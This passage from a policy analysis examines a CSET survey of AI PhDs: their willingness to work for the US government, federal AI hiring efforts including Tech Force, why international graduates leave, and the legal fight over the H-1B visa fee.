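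AI PhDs rated social impact among the least important job factors, though citizens cared about it more than noncitizens did, so it is a modest selling point. The claim about "plenty" matters more for policy because, if it is right, agencies should shift attention from their image to how they hire.

### Is 31 percent enough?

CSET identified nearly 3,500 people who earned AI doctorates at 20 universities between 2014 and 2018. If 58 percent were citizens and 37 percent of those would consider government, as in the survey, the number of willing citizens is

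3,500 × 0.58 × 0.37 ≈ 750

or about 150 for each graduating year. On the demand side, NSF (2024) projected that federal agencies would need 730 to 1,100 new AI workers in 2028 if their AI workforce grew by 17.6 percent in five years. About 400 to 600 of them would be recent graduates in civilian jobs. If agencies wanted a doctorate for one in five of those graduates, they would need 80 to 120 PhDs, and 150 willing citizens would just about do. If the AI workforce doubled instead, the same share would come to between 240 and 380 PhDs, and agencies would have to look well beyond these 20 universities. "Plenty" therefore depends on how many of the jobs need a PhD, which is what Zwetsloot said agencies had yet to work out.

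The calculation also assumes that everyone who would consider government ends up there, and employment records show that very few do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts the jobs of new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities. In 2024, 62.75 percent went into industry, 31.59 percent into academia and 1.96 percent into government. The underlying counts imply that government got nine people out of 459. (The report's text puts industry at 65 percent because it leaves out 17 people who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation.)

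Government did little better from 2014 to 2018, when most of CSET's respondents were graduating. The same chart implies that it hired about 21 of the 876 new AI PhDs who went into one of the three sectors, or 2.4 percent. The share is similar across computing as a whole. Of the 1,515 people who earned US computing doctorates in 2025 and whose employment is known, 44, or 2.9 percent, went into government, according to the Computing Research Association.

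Respondents were open to about two and a half sectors each, which explains part of the gap between the 31 percent who would consider government and the 2 percent who ended up there. If everyone had picked at random among the sectors they would consider, government would have received roughly 12 percent (31/2.5), still six times its actual share.

The records also undercount the people who work on government AI. They cover only first jobs, so they leave out anyone who moves to an agency later, and they classify federal contractors as industry. Zwetsloot said in the interview that LinkedIn data showed that contractors employ many people with AI skills. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), contractors helped build 72 percent of the AI applications that agencies had fully deployed by 2025 and whose development they described.

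### Why so few end up in government

The simplest explanation is that there were few jobs to take. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which about 1,600 mentioned AI skills. The annual number that did rose from zero in 2016 to 318 in 2024. Some agencies may have hired AI specialists under other descriptions, and one listing can fill several posts. Even so, many of CSET's respondents finished their doctorates when the government was advertising almost no jobs that mentioned AI skills.

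Pay matters too, but sources disagree about how much. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), by the White House's AI and Tech Talent Task Force, concedes that government cannot match private salaries for technical roles. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, argued in its 2021 final report that pay was not the biggest obstacle. It blamed the perception, "and too often the reality," that technologists in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools, in a chapter summarized in the commission's *Technical Talent in Government*. CSET's survey fits the commission's view somewhat better, because AI PhDs rated non-profit pay even lower than government pay but were about as willing to work for non-profits as for government.

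Citizenship rules shrink the pool of AI PhDs that government can hire, but they cannot account for most of the gap. Nonresidents earned 55 percent of US doctorates in AI software fields in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. If the same share of the 459 new AI PhDs were nonresidents and government could hire none of them, it would still have attracted only nine of about 207 eligible people, or 4 percent.

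Some people who do apply for government jobs drop out because hiring is slow. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarizes a closed meeting that CSET held in August 2024 on government as an employer of AI specialists. One participant said that attracting talent was not the issue, because many technologists were eager to work for government but dropped out during the long wait to be hired and start work. Many others agreed that this was the crucial problem. They also said that agencies hired people to "do AI" without a defined project and then steered them into general IT work. These are the impressions of a small invited group, but its members know the process, whereas most of CSET's survey respondents were judging it from outside.

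Competing offers presumably matter too, since companies and universities approached far more AI PhDs than government did. The size of this effect is unknown because no employment record shows how many graduates turned down a government job for a better one.

### From the hiring drive to Tech Force

Besides better advertising, the commission proposed specialist digital corps inside agencies, a degree-granting academy for civilian technologists, and a reserve whose members would work for government at least 38 days a year. A reserve would suit AI PhDs who would consider government but prefer a university or a company, because they could keep their main job. The commission also rejected leaving all development to contractors, arguing that agencies without their own experts cannot judge what they are buying.

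President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started a hiring drive that was a rough test of whether applicants were scarce. Officials opened a single website for federal AI jobs and contacted technologists directly. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force reports that AI applications to the government's technology programs rose by an average of 288 percent in the following month. Two fellowship programs received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in two weeks but expected to hire only 86 AI-related fellows in all of 2024.

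The increase in applications after the order is better evidence than the survey that recruiting can raise interest, because people actually applied. The evidence is still imperfect, because the order drew wide publicity when public interest in AI was intense, and some of the percentage increases probably started from very small numbers. The applicants also included lawyers, product managers and others without a doctorate.

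Hiring rose much less than applications. By the end of March 2024, agencies had directly hired just over 150 people for AI-related roles. They planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025 but said they needed at least 350 beyond those. The Defense Department, which the task force counted separately, planned to hire thousands. To speed up hiring, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for several kinds of AI job. Agencies used this option in about 30 percent of AI-related job announcements.

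The second Trump administration's staff cuts in early 2025 then put many of these recruits at risk. Agencies can dismiss employees more easily during probation, which can last up to three years, and many of the AI specialists had arrived less than a year earlier. Brookings could not determine how many of them left. There were also fewer new openings, with 160 listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026, about half as many as in 2024 alone.

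The administration later began recruiting again, with methods the Biden administration had also used, such as job sites for students and listings shared by several agencies (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). In July, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told graduates of a federal technology fellowship that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). By early August, OPM had set a goal that early-career workers make up at least 33 percent of outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

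The main new program is Tech Force, which started in December 2025 and places early-career technologists in agencies for two years. Its hires have been slow to start work. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), OPM had hired about 200 people by May 2026, but only 10 had started. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the goal of 1,000. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding, and another official said the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult.

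Tech Force recruits engineers rather than researchers, so it provides little evidence of demand for PhDs. A two-year term may appeal to people who see no long-term career in government, but it does not create a long-term career path. The program is also adding tracks for particular departments, such as the Pentagon's "War Force" (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Separate tracks make sense because AI staff rate individual agencies differently. A candidate who would never work on weapons can still apply to a civilian department.

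### Why international PhDs leave

Government hires few international PhDs, but immigration policy affects whether they stay to work for American universities and companies. Nearly all of them seem to want to work in the United States at some point. Of the respondents working elsewhere, 95 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to move there during their careers.

Aiken and colleagues report in their companion brief that 60 percent of the 69 non-citizen respondents working in the United States had significant difficulties with the U.S. immigration system. Only three of the 24 respondents (12 percent) working as foreigners in other countries had such difficulties there. Nearly four-fifths of those who had difficulties in the United States said this made them more likely to leave, though all of them were still in the country when they answered.

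The 43 respondents who had left gave other reasons more often:

| Reason for leaving | Rated it extremely relevant | Gave it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Job opportunities abroad | 60% | 35% |
| Family | 57% | 50% |
| US immigration system | 33% | 23% |

The job figure in the last column covers people who mentioned appealing research opportunities abroad. Aiken and colleagues conclude that immigration reform would keep some people in the United States but that others would leave anyway. They recommend combining reform with investment in American education.

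The table probably understates how much visas mattered to international PhDs. Comparing the two briefs shows that 11 of the 43 were US citizens, who needed no visa themselves, although a foreign spouse might have. If none of the 11 considered the immigration system extremely relevant, the share among the other 32 was about 44 percent. The reasons also overlap, because someone who cannot renew a visa will look for a job abroad and may later remember the job as the reason for leaving. The survey largely missed graduates who had gone to China.

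An autumn 2019 survey of AI conference authors by Zwetsloot and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which visa problems seem to be a common complaint but decide only a minority of moves. Of the authors living in the United States, 69 percent called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there, compared with 44 percent in the United Kingdom and 29 percent in Canada. Only about a quarter of all respondents gave immigration trouble as a factor in considering their own next move, though 40 percent of those in the United States with a foreign undergraduate degree did.

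Surveys of intentions cannot show how many people eventually leave the United States. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked science and engineering PhDs by the addresses on their publications. About 10 percent had left the country within five years of graduating and 25 percent within 15. Of those with AI-related dissertations, 20 to 30 percent left within 15 years. The study covers only graduates with at least five publications, so it misses most people who joined a company and stopped publishing.

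In CSET's sample, 17 percent worked abroad, most of them within six years of the doctorate. That share is higher than the five-year figure for science and engineering as a whole, perhaps because academics, who were overrepresented in the sample, move more often. By contrast, CRA reports that 93 percent of new US computing PhDs in 2025 took their first job in the country, but it lacks locations for 30 percent of graduates, and those who went abroad may be harder to trace.

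More than half of the PhDs who leave the United States within 15 years do so after the fifth year, so easing the move from a student visa to a first job would come too early to address many departures. Permanent residence may matter more, and 74 percent of the temporary residents in CSET's survey who worked in the United States planned to apply for it or for citizenship. Shvadron and colleagues cite earlier research in which immigration policy had a large effect on how many graduates stayed, which is a reason not to dismiss visas just because departing PhDs ranked them third.

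When scientists leave the United States, American companies still use much of their research. American patent holders account for about 70 percent of worldwide patent citations to the work these scientists published before leaving, and about 50 percent of citations to what they published afterward. But patent citations don't measure the loss of a teacher or a possible federal employee.

### Visa policy since the survey

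In January 2025, the White House Council of Economic Advisers (2025) wrote that demand for AI specialists appeared to be growing faster than supply. It still saw reducing the outflow of US-trained graduates as one way to increase that supply.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, one of the main ways employers hire foreigners for skilled jobs. He said the fee would protect American workers from cheaper foreign labor, according to Daily Herald's *What to know about Trump’s $100,000 fee on H-1B visas* (2026). In June 2026 a federal judge struck down the fee in a case brought by 20 states, and in July an appeals court refused to revive it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).

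Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B fee order while the court fight continued (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). The Department of Homeland Security also proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rulemaking process, with public comments due by September 24 (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*). By October 1, a second federal judge had blocked the original fee (Ramesh, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*).

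The effect of any such fee on AI PhDs would depend on its exemptions, above all on whether employers must pay it for graduates already in the country on student visas. Large AI companies could afford it more easily than start-ups, which international PhDs were especially inclined to found. CSET's survey took place years before the fee and did not measure how many people would leave because of it.

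### How CSET and others have used the survey

Most documented citations of the 2020 briefs come from CSET and its former survey team. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite both briefs as background to their study of conference authors, and CSET's 2022 report on AI faculty shortages uses the survey answers about computing power. The National Security Commission's summary of its chapter on technical talent makes many of the same points, but it bases its main claim about recruitment on staff discussions with two defense groups in May 2019, before CSET sent out its questionnaire. Hague and colleagues do not cite the survey either, although CSET published their report. The similar conclusions are therefore not evidence that the survey changed policy.

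CSET later used respondents' ranking of five national resources for building AI talent, which the two briefs had left out because fewer people answered that question. Seventy-seven percent ranked a strong university and research system first or second. Respondents most often put government research funding third, domestic science and technology education fourth, and policies and culture friendly to foreign talent last.

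CSET presents these answers as further support for its recommendations on the AI workforce. The support is weak, because an organization like CSET might recommend any of the five options, and respondents had to rank one of them last. CSET also favors immigration reform, which is part of the option respondents most often ranked last. That low rank shows only that AI PhDs thought other things mattered more, not that they thought openness to foreigners was unimportant. The top and bottom choices are also hard to separate in practice, since more than half of the people earning American doctorates in AI software fields come from abroad.
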